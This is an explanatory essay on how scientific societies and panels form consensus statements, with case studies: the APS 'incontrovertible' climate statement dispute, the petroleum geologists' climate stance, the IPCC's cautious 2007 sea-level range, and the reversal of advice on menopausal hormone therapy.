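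Other societies work in a similar way. At the American Geophysical Union, expert panels draft statements, members comment on them, and a committee, the Council and the Board then review the result (AGU, 2025). Some societies also consider their own interests. Under the American Anthropological Association's *Policy and Procedure for Statements*, a statement should represent as broad a consensus of members as possible and reflect relevant scholarship, but must not be "inimical to the AAA's interests".

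The final vote shows what a few dozen elected representatives think. Members' comments are weaker evidence than they look. In 2010 APS asked its whole membership about a policy statement for the first time, when it was preparing a commentary on its climate statement. APS News' *Council Passes Addendum to Climate Change Statement* (2010) gives the numbers:

| | Members | Share of those emailed |
|---|---|---|
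| Received the email | 46,034 | 100% |
| Looked at the text | 5,805 | 12.6% |
| Sent a comment | 1,767 | 3.8% |

The subcommittee judged 55% of the comments favourable and 26% unfavourable. The favourable ones came from about 2% of the members APS had emailed, and several councillors said the percentages probably did not represent the membership. The question was also narrow, so an unfavourable comment could have come from a member who thought the commentary conceded too much or from one who thought global warming was a hoax.

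Lucibella reported in APS News that Robert Austin, a councillor who wanted a different climate statement, called the exercise "a very flawed poll" and said APS should have hired a professional pollster. A proper survey would have shown what physicists believed, but not whether they had read the evidence. Another councillor, James Brasseur, opposed any vote of the membership because a vote might commit APS to unsound science.

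### One word in 2007

The dispute started when the American Geophysical Union asked APS to sign its statement on global warming. The Council preferred to write its own, according to APS News' *Climate Statement Gets Renewed Scrutiny* (2009). The panel drafted a statement, the Council modified it, and it passed on 18 November 2007 with one vote against.

The American Physical Society's statement on climate change was only 159 words long. The disputed sentence, as reprinted in Physics Today's *APS clarifies its statement on climate change* (2010), was "The evidence is incontrovertible: Global warming is occurring." The statement also said that "we" must start reducing emissions immediately.

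Read strictly, "incontrovertible" applied only to the planet's warming, which the IPCC had called "unequivocal" that year. But APS also asserted without qualification that human emissions were affecting the climate, and some readers took the word to cover the cause too. APS's president was still correcting them in 2012, in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* that Nelson (2012) reposted in *American Physical Society president*. "Incontrovertible" is also an odd choice for a scientific society, because it means that nobody can dispute the evidence, while "unequivocal" means only that the evidence supports one conclusion.

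How the word got into the statement is also disputed. Roger Cohen, a critic of the statement, wrote that a few people had produced the final version over lunch, after the responsible committee had approved a more moderate one (Cohen (2010), in *response from APS and those petitioning the APS*). APS News confirms only that the Council changed the panel's draft.

### The petition and the commentary

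In May 2009 Austin asked the Council to replace the statement. The Council postponed the question, and APS's president, Cherry Murray, appointed a committee of six under the MIT physicist Daniel Kleppner to advise her. Austin, Cohen and four others then wrote to *Nature* to publicise an open letter with more than 50 signatures. By November the letter had 160, including that of the Nobel laureate Ivar Giaever, according to Physics World's *APS rejects plea to alter stance on climate change* (2009).

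APS had about 47,000 members at the time, so the signatories amounted to roughly 0.3% of the membership, or slightly less because some of them had already left the society. Kleppner said this was "certainly not a majority opinion". He was surely right, but the number of signatures is a poor measure of dissent because nobody had asked the other members to choose a side.

The petitioners also objected to much more than the word "incontrovertible". Their alternative statement said that recent changes in climate were "neither exceptional nor persistent", that models were too unreliable to separate human from natural causes, and that extra carbon dioxide benefited plants and animals. A physicist who disliked "incontrovertible" but accepted the IPCC's findings would have had no reason to sign the petition.

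A week before the Council met, the petitioners emailed many members and gave them the councillors' addresses. Brasseur sorted the first 180 replies he received and found that 63% supported the existing statement and 37% opposed it, according to Lucibella. That is a far larger minority than 0.3%, though people with strong views were the most likely to write.

On 8 November nobody on the Council, including Austin, voted for the replacement (APS News' *Council Keeps Current Climate Change Statement*). The Council then voted 27 to 5 to have the panel review the 2007 text again for "clarity and tone". Will Happer, a Princeton physicist who had helped lead the petition, called this "a big victory". APS replied that it had rejected the replacement outright.

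The panel gave the job to four people who had not worked on the original and had taken no public position on climate change. They consulted five prominent climate researchers, some of them critics of the mainstream view, and wrote a commentary. Members' comments then led to more than 50 changes, a few of which corrected factual errors. Although consulting the members was a flawed way to poll them, it worked well as a review.

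The APS Council adopted *Climate Change Commentary* (2010) in April 2010 by 31 votes to 2. *Climate Change Commentary* called the evidence for rising temperatures "compelling" but admitted that "incontrovertible", the word used in the 2007 statement, is "rarely used in science" because science questions prevailing ideas. It also discussed uncertainties that the statement had left out, such as the effect of clouds. The commentary was nearly five times as long as the 2007 statement, which stayed in force unchanged.

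### Two resignations

The commentary didn't satisfy Harold Lewis, an emeritus physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had belonged to APS for 67 years. In October 2010 he resigned in an open letter that called global warming a "scam" and a "pseudoscientific fraud" (Lewis (2010), in *Prof. Hal W. Lewis resigns from the American Physical Society*). He blamed research money for it, and told APS's president, Curtis Callan, that Callan's own department at Princeton "would lose millions a year" if the bubble burst. According to APS, Callan answered that the department received no funding for climate science.

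Lewis's complaints about procedure were more reasonable. He said that Kleppner's committee had never met and had never spoken to any sceptics. The APS said that the committee had seriously reviewed "existing compilations of scientific research" (APS, 2009), which doesn't answer either point. Only APS members could read the committee's report.

Giaever resigned from APS in September 2011. He complained that people in APS could discuss whether the mass of the proton changes over time, "but the evidence of global warming is incontrovertible?" (Encyclopedia.pub). Physics Today's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist quits APS over climate change* (2011) pointed out that he had won his Nobel Prize for experiments on superconductors and had not done research on the climate.

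By then the critics had won a procedural change. In 2009 Austin had called for a formal way to involve members before APS adopted a statement. In April 2011 the Council gave its first approval to a bylaw that required APS to seek comments from every member, a requirement that remains today. The version APS published also required people with conflicts of interest to stay out of the process and barred the Council from redrafting a statement, which would have prevented it from modifying the panel's text as it did in 2007.

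### Koonin's workshop and the new text

APS reviews its statements every five years, and its review of the climate statement began in autumn 2013. Steven Koonin, a physicist who had been chief scientist at the oil company BP and then worked at the US Energy Department, chaired the review subcommittee. On 8 January 2014 he brought six climate scientists to Brooklyn for a one-day meeting. William Collins, Benjamin Santer and Isaac Held broadly represented the mainstream view, while Judith Curry, Richard Lindzen and John Christy disagreed with parts of it.

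Each expert had 30 minutes to speak, then took questions from the subcommittee and the other experts. Koonin limited the discussion to the physical science and warned that "unsupported appeals to authority" would not impress APS members. A court reporter recorded every word, and APS published the transcript, *Climate Change Statement Review Workshop* (2014), which runs to more than 460 pages. Few assessment bodies have published such a full record of experts arguing about evidence. In it, Collins, an IPCC lead author, acknowledged large uncertainties in the estimates of human influence, but also told the physicists that a calculation in their notes had ignored one of these uncertainties.

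Hearing from three scientists who supported the IPCC's case and three who disputed it was a good way for APS to find the case's weak points, but the even split did not reflect opinion among climate scientists, who were nowhere near evenly divided. APS avoided the deadlock of NIH's evenly split panels by using the six as witnesses and having others write the statement.

In February the panel voted 15 to 4 against keeping the 2007 text, according to its minutes (APS). It left open several other options, including a "null statement". A different subcommittee presented a new draft in June, and Koonin resigned from the review in August. APS (2015) said he wanted to give a more detailed view than a short statement allows, and denied a press report of a "coup d'état". In September Koonin argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that climate science is "not settled".

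More than 1,100 members of the American Physical Society (APS) commented on its draft climate statement in 2015. The panel described the comments in its minutes as "overwhelmingly supportive". The APS Council adopted the *15.3 Statement on Earth's Changing Climate* that November and the present version, *Statement on Earth's Changing Climate*, in 2021.

| | 2007 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | "incontrovertible" (that warming is occurring) | "multiple lines of evidence indicate" | "multiple lines of evidence strongly support" |
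| Human role | Emissions affect the climate | "increasingly dominant effect" on warming | Greenhouse gases are "the dominant driver" |
| Policy | "We must reduce emissions" | Supports actions to reduce emissions | Repeats the 2015 call |

The 2015 statement went further than the previous one on the most important question, how much of the warming was due to humans, which the previous one had not addressed. News coverage that year nevertheless treated the loss of "incontrovertible" as a retreat. The 2015 statement also added that natural variability was "significant" and that the size of future effects was uncertain. The 2021 statement dropped both remarks, and the Council approved it unanimously, according to Barnstone (2022), in *APS Council Approves Revised Statement on Earth's Changing Climate*.

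The dispute resurfaced in 2025, when APS's chief executive told the Energy Department that its climate report was "directly at odds" with the 2021 statement (Bagger (2025), in *APS Public Comment to the Department of Energy*). Koonin, Curry and Christy were three of the report's five authors.

### Who should speak for physicists?

The dissenters made two arguments that didn't depend on their views about the climate. One was that a scientific society should never declare a question closed, because its members' job is to keep testing accepted ideas. The other was that most physicists don't study the climate, so APS should not announce a conclusion on their behalf, as it had in 2007 without asking them.

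The first argument was right about the word, as APS more or less conceded in 2010, but that doesn't mean a society should avoid firm conclusions. Physicists state many things as fact while remaining willing to change their minds, and the petitioners themselves wanted APS to make some confident claims about past temperatures.

Defenders replied to the second argument that much of climate science is physics, such as how gases absorb radiation and how fluids move, so physicists can check parts of the case themselves. For the rest, the APS had relied on the IPCC, whose authors had spent years on the literature. Few APS members could have done better in their spare time, and it is usually sensible for people outside a field to defer to a more thorough assessment. The same reasoning counts against Lewis and Giaever, who were no more expert on the climate than the councillors they criticised.

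If APS relies on the IPCC, its statement adds little independent evidence that the IPCC is right. The 2007 statement cited no source, so readers could not tell from it whether APS had relied on the IPCC. The 2015 statement cited the IPCC, and the 2021 statement attributes its evidence to IPCC reports and gives a reference for almost every claim. A list of dozens of societies that endorse the consensus on climate change may therefore count one assessment many times.

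The references also make the text easier to check. For example, the 2021 statement says that human-caused changes to the climate system are accelerating, but its note cites an IPCC passage on whether recent warming is mostly human-caused, which is a separate question. The claim may well be true, but the reference remained uncorrected after member comments and a unanimous Council vote.

### The petroleum geologists

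Relatively few APS members had a financial stake in climate policy, but many members of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) look for oil and gas for a living. In its 1999 statement, the AAPG said that projected warming would "fall well within documented natural variations in past climate" (AAPG Explorer's *Members Can View Climate Card Online*). Geologists know better than most people how much the climate has varied, but past variation doesn't establish what is causing the present warming, or whether modern cities and farms could cope with it.

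Many members disliked the statement and argued about it by email for almost two years. In January 2007 the association's president appointed a committee of seven to write a new one. The draft received 93 online responses before the Executive Committee approved a final version, according to AAPG Explorer's *Climate Statement Prompted Changes*. In a passage quoted by the blog Daily Kos, the association accepted that the planet had been warming since the 19th century, but attributed the conclusions about this warming "mainly" to climate scientists.

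AAPG's leaders have been unusually frank about their members' interests. A column published by AAPG asked whether taking a stand on climate change would help members find oil and gas or save jobs in petroleum geology, answered "No", and called the subject "peripheral at best to our science". The APS dissenters also wanted their society to be more modest about a field that wasn't its own, but at AAPG such modesty suited the members' employers.

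For a later statement, AAPG's Executive Committee surveyed members and consulted its Corporate Advisory Board. It decided that the text had to reflect the association's mission and "the values of our members", according to AAPG Explorer's *Announcing the AAPG Climate Statement*. Surveying the members is close to what Austin had wanted APS to do. The survey probably made the statement a better guide to what petroleum geologists think, but that is of little use to a reader who wants to know what is warming the planet.

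The Geological Society of America's *GSA Position Statement* names human-induced increases in greenhouse gases as the main drivers of recent warming, so training in geology doesn't explain AAPG's caution. Comparing two societies can't prove that their members' jobs made the difference, and some petroleum geologists no doubt distrusted the climate models for scientific reasons. The column is stronger evidence, because in it AAPG's leadership treated the effect on the industry as a factor in deciding whether to speak.

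## Does the search for consensus make findings too cautious?

Governments and scientific societies both rely on the IPCC, so a consistent error in its reports would spread widely. The physicists who resigned from APS thought climate science erred towards alarm. Some climate scientists, including several IPCC authors, believe the IPCC's assessments are too cautious, partly because of the search for consensus.

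Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist and IPCC lead author, argued in an interview with Peck (2007), *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, that a group which publishes only what all its members accept will leave out serious outcomes that nobody understands well. The reasoning is that members will disagree about how probable such outcomes are, and the easiest way to finish the chapter is to say little about them. He said the neglected parts may matter most, because "that's where the big, big changes could be".

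### Five authors and one word

A panel can lose precision when it settles on wording that every author accepts. Suppose five authors privately put the chance that the sea will rise by more than a metre this century at 1, 2, 5, 15 and 30%. All five can sign a statement that calls such a rise "unlikely", which means 0 to 33% on the IPCC's scale. They can't all sign one that calls it "very unlikely", which means 0 to 10%.

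Suppose a town could build a sea wall for £8 million. The wall would prevent £100 million of damage if the sea rose by more than a metre, and would otherwise be useless. It is worth the money if the chance of such a rise is above 8%.

| What the panel reports | What the town reads | Is the wall worth building? |
|---|---|---|
| The shared term | "Unlikely" (0–33%) | Impossible to tell |
| The average | 10.6% | Yes |
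| The full spread | 1, 2, 5, 15 and 30% | No on three estimates, yes on two |

The average is (1 + 2 + 5 + 15 + 30) ÷ 5 = 10.6%. This gives the town a clear answer, but more than half of the total comes from one author. Without that author, the average would be 5.75% and the town would keep its money. The town could see this from the full spread, but it would also need the authors' reasons, because the author who said 30% may have seen a new measurement or may just be pessimistic.

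The word "unlikely" doesn't by itself bias a finding towards caution, because it hides the 1% estimate as well as the 30% one. A reader who guessed the middle of the range would say about 16%, which is above the average. *Scientific consensus-seeking*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, describes both complaints. Some scientists object that consensus produces conservative results, and some philosophers object that it masks legitimate disagreement.

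The lean towards caution arises when a panel publishes only its likely range. If a rise of more than a metre is unlikely, a rise of up to a metre is likely, so the panel's table will leave out the larger rise.

### The 2007 sea-level range

The IPCC's fourth assessment did something similar. Its 2007 Summary for Policymakers gave a range of 18 to 59 cm for sea-level rise by the end of the century. This range covered the expansion of seawater as it warms, the melting of glaciers, and surface melting of the ice sheets. It also included the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, on the assumption that this would continue at about the rate of 1993 to 2003.

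They had reason to doubt that assumption. In early 2002 a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica had broken up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it had then sped up. The models of the time could reproduce neither event. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, describe four options the authors had: using the models and explaining their faults, giving several rough estimates, presenting their figure as a probable lower bound, or, as they chose to do, making no forecast of how the flow might change.

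The summary did warn that faster ice flow could add 10 to 20 cm to the upper figures, and that larger values "cannot be excluded" (quoted in full on RealClimate, 2007, a blog by climate scientists). But it did not mention the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres.

That September, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that policymakers would focus on the numbers and miss the more extreme possibilities. In a passage reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they pointed out that the range was narrower than the one in the 2001 report and that its upper limit was lower. Yet scientists had just learned that they understood the ice sheets less well than they had thought.

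IPCC authors led by Susan Solomon replied in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), that the article made "several misleading statements", and pointed to the warning in the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that readers notice a number in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications around it. People were already citing 59 cm as the maximum.

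The summary did disclose the gap, as Solomon's group said. A careful reader could have added the extra 20 cm to get 79 cm, and the summary warned that even this might be too low. But the critics were right about how people would use the table.

It is less clear that consensus caused the omission. Several of the authors told Brysse and colleagues that the omission was the best judgement possible with the information they had. Rougher methods of estimating the ice loss were only just emerging, and the papers had not passed peer review in time. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) found no new projections of global sea level published between the 2001 and 2007 reports. A single author following the IPCC's rules on sources might have made the same omission.

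The comparison with 2001 is also less damaging than it looks, because the IPCC kept changing what its range meant. Garner and colleagues list the figures:

| IPCC report | Projected rise this century | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 31–110 cm | Lowest to highest result across emissions scenarios |
| 1996 | 13–94 cm | The same |
| 2001 | 9–88 cm | The same |
| 2007 | 18–59 cm | The 5th to 95th percentiles across scenarios |
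| 2013 | 26–82 cm | The "likely" range across scenarios |

A footnote in the 2007 summary explained that the 2001 range would have been similar if its authors had treated uncertainty the same way. The range rose again in 2013, mainly because it included faster changes in the ice sheets.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues argue that the 2007 decision fits a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Arctic sea ice shrank faster than the models had simulated. None of the IPCC's projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release.

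Garner and colleagues looked for the same tendency in a database of 74 sea-level studies. For high emissions, most upper estimates from individual studies were above the IPCC's. They suggest that a large group of authors may be drawn to conservative results, but they also give more ordinary explanations. The IPCC's 2013 range ran roughly from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, while many studies reported the 95th, which is bound to be higher. A higher estimate for 2100 is also not necessarily a better one.

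The book *Discerning Experts* (2019), by Oppenheimer, Oreskes and others, adds three detailed histories. The one on West Antarctica covers assessments from the early 1980s to 2007, which mostly gave low estimates of how much the ice sheet would raise sea level.

Its history of ozone research partly supports the charge that seeking consensus makes findings too cautious. Until 1985, assessments projected ozone loss from reactions between gases. Most researchers had discounted reactions on the surfaces of particles, which turned out to cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Assessment panels played down these reactions, but so did nearly everyone who built a model, so the panels mostly repeated the field's mistake. Organisers also kept some leading ozone researchers off the panels for having campaigned for controls. One of them, Sherwood Rowland, later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone.

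The third history, about acid rain, concerns a different problem. A US government programme studied the subject from 1980, and for most of the decade opponents of regulation, including officials, used the uncertainty that scientists acknowledged to justify delaying limits on sulphur emissions. They could have done so even if every estimate had been right.

These works are not independent. Oppenheimer co-wrote the 2007 article, the 2013 paper and the book, and the same West Antarctic case is central to all three.

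### Accurate and overestimated projections

Projections of global temperature do not show the same tendency. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, four were too warm and three too cool.

A projection can fail because the model misrepresents the climate or because it assumes the wrong future emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated each model's ratio of warming to forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences. They multiplied this ratio by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and compared the result with the same calculation for the real world. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were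 consistent with observations.

The best-known overestimate is the middle scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988, which projected about 54% more warming than occurred. Much of the error came from assuming too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, also projected too much warming, because it overestimated the growth in forcing by 55%.

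This is good evidence that climate scientists don't underestimate everything. It is weaker evidence about the effect of seeking consensus, since only three of the 17 projections came from IPCC reports. Global temperature is also among the best-understood quantities in climate science, while the charge of excessive caution concerns outcomes that scientists understand poorly.

Even for sea level, the result depends on which report one picks. *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025), from Tulane University, compares the IPCC's 1996 projection of almost 8 cm of rise over the next 30 years with the observed 9 cm. That error is much smaller than the one in the 2001 report. The close match was partly luck, because the 1996 report underestimated the contribution of the ice sheets by more than 2 cm and must have overestimated something else. *Evolution of 21st century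 sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (Slangen et al., 2022) finds that the 2013 projections have also matched observations well so far.

Anyone who wants to show a bias can find examples in either direction. The mistaken date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers greatly overestimated how fast they would melt. *Open letter from US scientists on climategate* (2010) contrasts the few errors in the 2007 report with hundreds of unchallenged statements. That was a fair reply to people who judged the whole report by one mistake, although an unchallenged statement can still be wrong. The same reply applies to a list of famous underestimates, and Brysse and colleagues concede that their cases are a small part of all climate projections.

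A fairer test would take every numerical projection in a report and count how many turned out too high and how many too low. If errors were equally likely in both directions, five independent projections would all come out too low about 3% of the time. But climate projections are rarely independent, so one mistake could make several of them wrong.

Such a count would still not settle the matter, because it can't include estimates that the authors never gave. It also can't easily test small risks, since an event given a 5% chance may not happen even if the estimate was exactly right. The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism than critics sometimes make. For many years the IPCC gave too little attention in its headline figures to how the ice sheets might change, but its main estimates of warming have not been consistently low.

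### Four possible causes

Unanimity is only one explanation for this caution. If it were the main cause, panel members should privately expect worse outcomes than they publish. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that this was true of some IPCC scenarios. A 2014 survey cited by Garner and colleagues also found that most sea-level experts expected a larger rise than the IPCC's likely range. The survey is suggestive, but the people surveyed had not necessarily written the report.

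Another possibility is that scientists are cautious even when they work alone. They are trained to demand strong evidence for a surprising claim, and they usually treat a false alarm as a worse mistake than a missed effect. Brysse and colleagues point to the theory that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs. Many geologists resisted it in the 1980s partly because it seemed too dramatic, although no industry or government had anything to lose. This explanation fits the ozone case, where most of the field made the same mistake, better than it fits Hansen's warm projection of 1988.

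Fear of attack may also make scientists cautious. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole did form in 2011. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought the attacks on the climate scientist Ben Santer after the 1995 assessment had made later authors more careful.

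Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, combines the last two explanations. He argues that scientists hold back from warning about ice sheets because they worry more about raising a false alarm than about warning too late. Brysse and colleagues doubt that fear explains all of the caution, since IPCC authors come from many countries and the worst attacks were in the United States. They think outside pressure matters because it pushes scientists in a direction they already favour.

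Government pressure is the least convincing explanation for the 2007 range. Governments can weaken a summary during approval, but by then the authors had already decided to leave faster ice flow out of their projections.

These explanations call for different remedies. Asking the same scientists separately should produce higher estimates if unanimity is the problem, but not if they are cautious as individuals.

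### Asking experts separately

In structured expert elicitation, organisers ask a small group of specialists separately for a best estimate and a range for the same quantities. In one common version, the experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers can check, and those who do well get more weight. If the five invented authors received weights of 10, 10, 20, 40 and 20%, their combined estimate would be 13.3% instead of 10.6%. Nobody has to agree with the result, and the organisers can publish the individual answers beside it.

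Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used the method for Greenland and Antarctica in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. The table gives the experts' combined estimates of how much the ice sheets alone will add to sea level by 2100.

| Warming | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

With 5°C of warming, the experts estimated a 1 in 20 chance that the ice would add more than 178 cm to sea level. Expanding seawater and melting glaciers would raise it further, so Bamber and colleagues advised planners to consider a total rise of more than 2 metres. The top of the IPCC's likely range in 2013 was 98 cm for the highest emissions. The two figures differ partly because they describe different percentiles. One of the researchers, Willy Aspinall, said in a University of Bristol press release that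 focusing only on the likely range "may be misleading".

Elicitation has weaknesses of its own. It turns opinions into precise-looking numbers, and the result depends on whom the organisers invite. Experts who have read the same papers may share the same mistakes. Doing well on test questions about known facts may be a poor guide to who can predict the state of an ice sheet 80 years from now. The method can't replace missing evidence, but it shows how far the experts disagree.

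### What the sixth assessment changed

In its 2013 report, the IPCC called the models' 90% range only "likely" to allow for what the models missed. According to RealClimate (2021), the sixth assessment instead separated two kinds of uncertainty. Its likely range covers only processes that scientists can model with some confidence, while a separate "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" describes ice shelves breaking up early and the ice behind them collapsing.

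The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* warned that with very high emissions, a sea-level rise "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150" could not be ruled out. Its main sea-level graph shows this possibility as a separate dashed curve. According to the IPCC's notes on a later version of the graph, the curve shows the 83rd percentile of projections that include the poorly understood ice processes.

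Governments approved that summary line by line, so consensus doesn't always force a panel to leave out the worst cases. The authors only had to agree that the evidence could not rule out a collapse of the ice, not that it would happen or how probable it was.

The new wording is still of limited use to someone deciding whether to build a wall, because "cannot be ruled out" could mean a chance of 0.1% or 10%. The operator of a coastal nuclear power station might prepare for a 2-metre rise in either case, but a town with a small budget would want a number. The five invented authors could have provided numbers and kept to the rule of unanimity by all signing a statement that their estimates ran from 1 to 30%, followed by an explanation of why they differed.

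## Consensus statements that were later overturned

Panels can also agree confidently on advice that their evidence doesn't support. Medicine has the best-documented examples, because a large randomised trial can test a recommendation directly. Two well-known American cases are the advice that healthy women take hormones after menopause to protect their hearts, and the advice that everybody eat less fat. Part of the original advice survived in both cases.

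### Hormones for the heart

Doctors have prescribed oestrogen for hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause since the 1940s. Women who still have a womb also take a progestogen, a second hormone, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb's lining. Hardly anyone disputes that the treatment relieves symptoms. But many doctors also believed that even women without symptoms should take hormones for years to avoid heart disease, and that consensus was later overturned.

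Some evidence supported the belief that oestrogen protected women against heart disease. Women whose ovaries had been removed before menopause had more heart disease. In 1991 the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed 48,470 postmenopausal women for up to ten years, reported that women taking oestrogen had serious heart disease at little more than half the rate of women who had never taken it.

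The next year the American College of Physicians advised all women to consider preventive hormone therapy after menopause. *Overview of Aging, Skin Health, Estrogen, Menopause and HRT* describes how doctors often prescribed hormones to women without significant symptoms, sometimes for decades. More than one in four US women took oestrogen in the 1990s (Perrone, 2025, *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*). The US Preventive Services Task Force disagreed with the advice in 1996, finding too little evidence to recommend hormones to all women. In 1998 a trial in women who already had heart disease found no overall benefit.

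The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large programme funded by the US government, tested the idea in generally healthy women. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports the main results. Researchers at 40 centres recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who had a womb. They gave 8,506 of them a daily pill containing oestrogen and a progestogen, and the other 8,102 a placebo. The trial was due to last 8.5 years, but its safety board recommended stopping it after an average of 5.2 years because breast cancer cases had passed a preset limit and harms exceeded benefits overall.

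In the table, a hazard ratio of 1.29 means that the event happened at a 29% higher rate among women on hormones.

| Outcome | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval | Difference per 10,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 | 1.02 to 1.63 | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 | 1.07 to 1.85 | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 | 1.39 to 3.25 | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 | 1.00 to 1.59 | 8 more |
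| Bowel cancer | 0.63 | 0.43 to 0.92 | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 | 0.45 to 0.98 | 5 fewer |

Total deaths hardly differed. By the trial's combined index, hormones caused 19 more serious events per 10,000 women a year, or roughly one for every 100 women over the whole trial. A woman with severe hot flushes might accept that risk, but it is much harder to justify for a pill meant to prevent disease in healthy women.

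When researchers later analysed the final case records, the hazard ratio for heart disease fell to 1.24, with a confidence interval that just reached 1. The trial was therefore stronger evidence that hormones don't protect the heart than that they damage it.

### Why the earlier studies misled

Women who chose to take hormones tended to be richer and healthier than those who didn't, and researchers could not fully adjust for the difference. The earlier studies also missed some early harm. In the trial, heart attack risk rose mainly in the first few years, but the Nurses' Health Study sent questionnaires every two years, so a woman who started hormones and had a heart attack before the next questionnaire might not count as a user.

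In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if they came from a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not. Most of the apparent protection disappeared. In the first two years, heart disease was about 40% more common among women who had started hormones than among those who had not, though that difference could have been chance. Over the whole period, it was about equally common in both groups.

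Age may explain some of the remaining difference. Women in the trial were 63 on average, while most women in the observational studies had started hormones around menopause. According to the "timing hypothesis", oestrogen helps arteries that are still healthy but not ones that have already narrowed.

The observational studies weren't wrong about everything. Several had already linked hormones to breast cancer and blood clots, and the trial confirmed both.

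### Correcting the correction

After 2002, prescriptions fell sharply among women of all ages, including younger women with symptoms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on all oestrogen products, and the warning did not distinguish between younger and older women.

Later analyses suggest it should have. *The impact of hormone replacement therapy on cardiovascular health in postmenopausal women* gives a hazard ratio for coronary heart disease of 0.76 (interval 0.50 to 1.16) for women who started hormones within ten years of menopause or before 60, and 0.59 (0.38 to 0.90) for those on oestrogen alone, which the WHI tested in a separate trial of women without a womb. The risk was higher in women who started at 70 or later. Perrone describes a further analysis, from September 2025, that found no increase in heart problems among women in their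 fifties, an increase among those in their seventies, and unclear results for those in between.

These comparisons deserve some caution because researchers made them after the main results were known, and because few women in their fifties have heart attacks. The trial's investigators say a trial large enough to test the timing hypothesis isn't feasible (WHI (2025)). A smaller trial, ELITE, found that artery walls thickened more slowly in women who started oestrogen within six years of menopause, but it didn't show that they had fewer heart attacks.

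On 10 November 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that the FDA would remove the boxed warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. HHS said the boxed warning about cancer of the womb's lining would stay on products that deliver oestrogen alone to the whole body. Information about the other risks remains further down the label. Regulators approved the first six revised labels on 12 February 2026 (Iuhas, Marinescu and colleagues, 2026, *From Established Care to Precision Menopause Medicine*).

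The new labels recommend starting treatment before age 60 or within ten years of menopause, which fits the later analyses. But officials also revived claims that the 2002 trial had discredited. HHS said hormones might cut cardiovascular disease by as much as 50% and Alzheimer's disease by 35%. *Updated Labeling for Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, by the FDA's leaders (Makary, Nguyen and colleagues), cites a 1991 paper for the cardiovascular claim and a 1996 paper for the Alzheimer's claim, both based on observational evidence from before the trial.

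HHS also called the increase in breast cancer diagnoses statistically non-significant. That was arguable in 2002, when the lower end of the confidence interval was 1. With longer follow-up, *Estrogen plus progestin and breast cancer incidence and mortality in postmenopausal women* reported almost the same hazard ratio, 1.25, with a narrower interval of 1.07 to 1.46. Makary and colleagues attribute the increase to a progestogen that is no longer in common use. They may be right that newer ones are safer, but no large randomised trial has compared them.

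FDA commissioner Marty Makary invited a dozen experts to a meeting in July 2025 instead of asking one of the agency's standing advisory committees to examine the change. Most of the experts already supported hormone therapy, and many advised drug companies or prescribed hormones in private practice. Makary told reporters that formal committee meetings were "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive". In February 2026 former members of the trial's safety board called for a transparent advisory panel.

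Specialists broadly welcomed the change for low-dose vaginal oestrogen, little of which reaches the rest of the body. They were divided about pills and patches. The Menopause Society stressed that these still carry risks for some women, and the International Menopause Society did not support removing all the warnings from pills and patches. JoAnn Manson, a Harvard researcher who worked on the original trial, thought removing the warning would encourage more individualised decisions, but she considered the evidence for wider health benefits less conclusive than Makary claimed.

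The WHI's investigators took no position on the warning, but they stand by their original conclusion that women should not take oral hormones to prevent chronic disease. The 2025 change therefore corrected an overreaction to the trial without overturning its finding about prevention.

### Total fat and saturated fat

The official advice on dietary fat combined two claims that have fared differently. One was that people should eat less fat of every kind, and the other was that they should eat less saturated fat, which comes mainly from meat and dairy and raises LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in arteries.

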